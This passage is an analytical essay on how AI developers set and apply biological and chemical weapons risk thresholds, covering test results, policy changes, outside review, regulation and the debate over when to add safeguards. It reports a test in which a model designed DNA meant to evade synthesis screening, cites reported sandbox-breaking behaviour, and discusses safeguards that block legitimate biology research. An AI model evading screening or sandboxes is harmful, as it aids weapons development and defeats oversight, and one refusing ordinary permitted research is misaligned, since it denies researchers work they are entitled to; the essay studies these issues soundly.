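Gupta and colleagues tried to make Amazon's wording testable. They define a mass-casualty weapon as one meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and expert-level instruction as comparable to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. For reliability, they require users to succeed "with a given frequency", but don't specify it. This frequency is probably the most important number in the threshold, because the same model could meet the threshold if the required frequency were 5% but not if it were 50%.

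### From test scores to a judgment

Anthropic set thresholds for Mythos 5.1 on three automated tests related to known biological weapons, and the model exceeded them on two. On a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic would treat a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology questions, the threshold was the experts' average, and the model scored more than twice that. In the third test, the model had to design DNA that would work but escape the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The lower of the test's two levels of concern required success with all ten pathogens, and the model succeeded with one.

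Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold for known weapons (CB-1). That conclusion can't be calculated from the scores. Nobody has shown that a model starts to help people significantly at a score of 0.80, so 0.79 would have been about as worrying as 0.81. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

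Choosing a marker in advance still helps, because a developer then finds it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Amazon's rule for its uplift trial goes further by specifying which combination of results counts as material uplift. This leaves less to decide afterwards, but a strict rule can still miss a real danger.

A numerical threshold can still leave room for dispute. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic estimated a 1.88-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. The interval includes 2, so the estimate could not show whether the pace had doubled. A day after releasing the model, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it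 had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Anthropic's decisions since May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the policy then in force allowed it to deploy a model that either was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds or had crossed one and had the stricter protections in place. To use the weaker protections, Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was well short of the threshold. The planning trial with Opus 4 left too much doubt for that, so Anthropic applied the stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. It could have released the same model with the weaker protections under a rule that required proof of danger before stricter ones applied.

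In February 2026, Anthropic began putting less emphasis on whether a particular test can rule danger in or out, and instead giving an overall assessment of risk that takes its safeguards into account. It still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

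The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

An overall judgment can take account of conflicting tests and of how well the safeguards work, which a single pass mark can't. But outsiders can check whether a company followed a pass mark much more easily than whether it judged well. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new policy, that its capability assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgments. The model had done so well on many of the objectively scored tests that they were no longer much use.

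Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as a CB-1 model but judged it to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It believed the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model. It still withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and noted that its policy did not require this. This was the most restrictive release decision in the series, and it was not based on the thresholds.

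In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the same two categories, though with less confidence about CB-2, which it had reworded by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August risk report accepts that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November also stayed below CB-2.

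A finding that a model had crossed CB-2 might make little difference to users, but it would matter more as a warning to governments and other developers. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers about them. It had already applied expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and 5.1, despite judging both to be below the threshold. Much stronger measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, appear only in its recommendations for the industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

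### Outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Soon after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They were much less satisfied with Anthropic's method, which depended heavily on a small number of experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic also appeared to have added no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and the reviewers doubted that slow exercises with experts could keep up with more capable models.

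The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 per person. This difference doesn't prove that a bigger budget would have raised the model's score, but Anthropic could find out by running the test with several budgets, as the reviewers suggested. If the score kept rising, the published result would understate what a well-funded team could get from the model.

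The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. Outsiders did take part in the testing. For example, Frontier Design Group helped run the crop disease exercise, and independent experts graded it. But helping with one exercise is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic had gone further on automated AI research. METR (2026) published an outside review of that section of the February risk report, then prepared an updated version to cover changes Anthropic planned to make.

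Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions. Biological risk alone doesn't trigger this requirement, but the reviewers see every section of the report, including those on weapons. Anthropic's November finding about AI research could therefore lead to an outside review of its biological evidence too. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, but The Next Web reported after the August report that the trust had not done so.

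For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran larger exercises, with 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 in one about rare-earth metals. Of these 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. The question is fair, because a model could save teams months of work and still leave them with plans that fail. Without a rule set in advance, Anthropic could emphasise either result.

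More outside testing would not necessarily solve this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These groups can check how a test was run, but not whether Anthropic followed its own rule if the rule doesn't specify which results count.

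### What developers publish and what the law requires

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for uplift trials at seven companies. It counted one, Anthropic's bioweapon planning trial, and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The count was probably limited to recent models, since it left out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and Meta's hacking trial, both from 2024.

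Since then, Anthropic has published several more trials, and Amazon, which was not in the comparison, has published a much larger one. But the model card for a new model still often doesn't include a controlled comparison of people with and without that model.

Developers also leave out information about the tests they do run. The STREAM reporting standard was meant to help readers understand what a developer tested, how, and how the results affected its decisions. Gupta and colleagues note that when STREAM's designers applied it to existing reports, none met all the criteria. Better reporting would let outsiders judge how strong the evidence is, but a fully documented test can still be a poor proxy for harm.

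None of the main laws on advanced models specifically requires an uplift trial. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, lists human uplift studies as one option alongside benchmarks and red-teaming. A developer can therefore choose a cheaper method if it can defend the choice.

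California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no limit on uplift. A company with a vague threshold may therefore find it easier to comply than one that commits to a number. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027.

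The legal definition of catastrophe is also much broader than the one in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, whereas CB-2 concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model well below CB-2 could still pose a risk the company has to report.

### Should safeguards wait for proof of uplift?

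Some people think developers should restrict a model before a trial has shown uplift, because trials are slow and a mistake could be irreversible. Others think developers should have to show uplift first, because safeguards block legitimate research.

Trials are slow. The Active Site trial put novices in the laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and its results came out only in 2026. A developer that waited for such results before adding safeguards could leave several new models unprotected.

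A mistaken decision to release a model is harder to reverse if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. The developer of a hosted model can tighten safeguards within days, but only after noticing the danger, and a careful attacker might give no warning. In either case, adding safeguards after a successful attack would not undo the deaths.

People who favour acting early also tend to assume that a developer can easily loosen safeguards that turn out to be too strict. Anthropic's record gives this some support. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, two months after releasing it. In November, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. But it made these changes to reduce false alarms, not because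 a trial had shown that the model gave less uplift than it had feared. Most biology research tasks remain blocked, according to Help Net Security, and researchers can't recover the time they have already lost.

The burden on researchers is the best argument for requiring evidence first. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist writes that rules modelled on Fable 5's original safeguards would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that it understands biology, and worries that governments will respond with harsh regulation.

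Better filters can reduce these drawbacks but probably can't remove them. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), an account of five cases that Anthropic investigated, explains that legitimate research on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens. A filter that judges only the request will therefore block some legitimate work or allow some dangerous work. Anthropic responds by checking who is asking. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), its safeguards let it offer Fable to everyone, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This should help established laboratories, but it may be less useful to students and independent researchers, who have no organisation to apply through.

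The case for waiting is weaker if it relies on a lack of proven uplift as evidence that uplift is small. Amazon's biological trial and the Active Site trial could both have missed important effects, and the models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old.

A rule that requires proof of a dangerous effect before safeguards are added would also give developers a reason to run small trials. Trials with fewer participants are less likely to find a significant effect, so a company could go longer without safeguards. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, a company that wants weaker safeguards needs a trial large enough to rule out a dangerous effect. This is a better incentive, although small developers might struggle to pay for such trials.

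The strength of evidence required to justify safeguards should depend on the size of the possible harm. If safeguards cost $500 million a year in delayed research and an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, the safeguards are worth having when they lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.05 percentage points. No trial could measure such a small change, so requiring proof would mean never adopting the safeguards. If the attack would instead cause $10 billion of damage, the safeguards would have to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points, and strong evidence of that would be a reasonable requirement.

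These figures are invented, but they suggest that developers should act early to block help with weapons that could start a pandemic and be much slower to block help with ordinary biology. A developer that acts before it has evidence should also commit to a trial date and to a result that would make it loosen the safeguards. Otherwise, precautionary restrictions could last indefinitely without anyone finding out whether they were needed.
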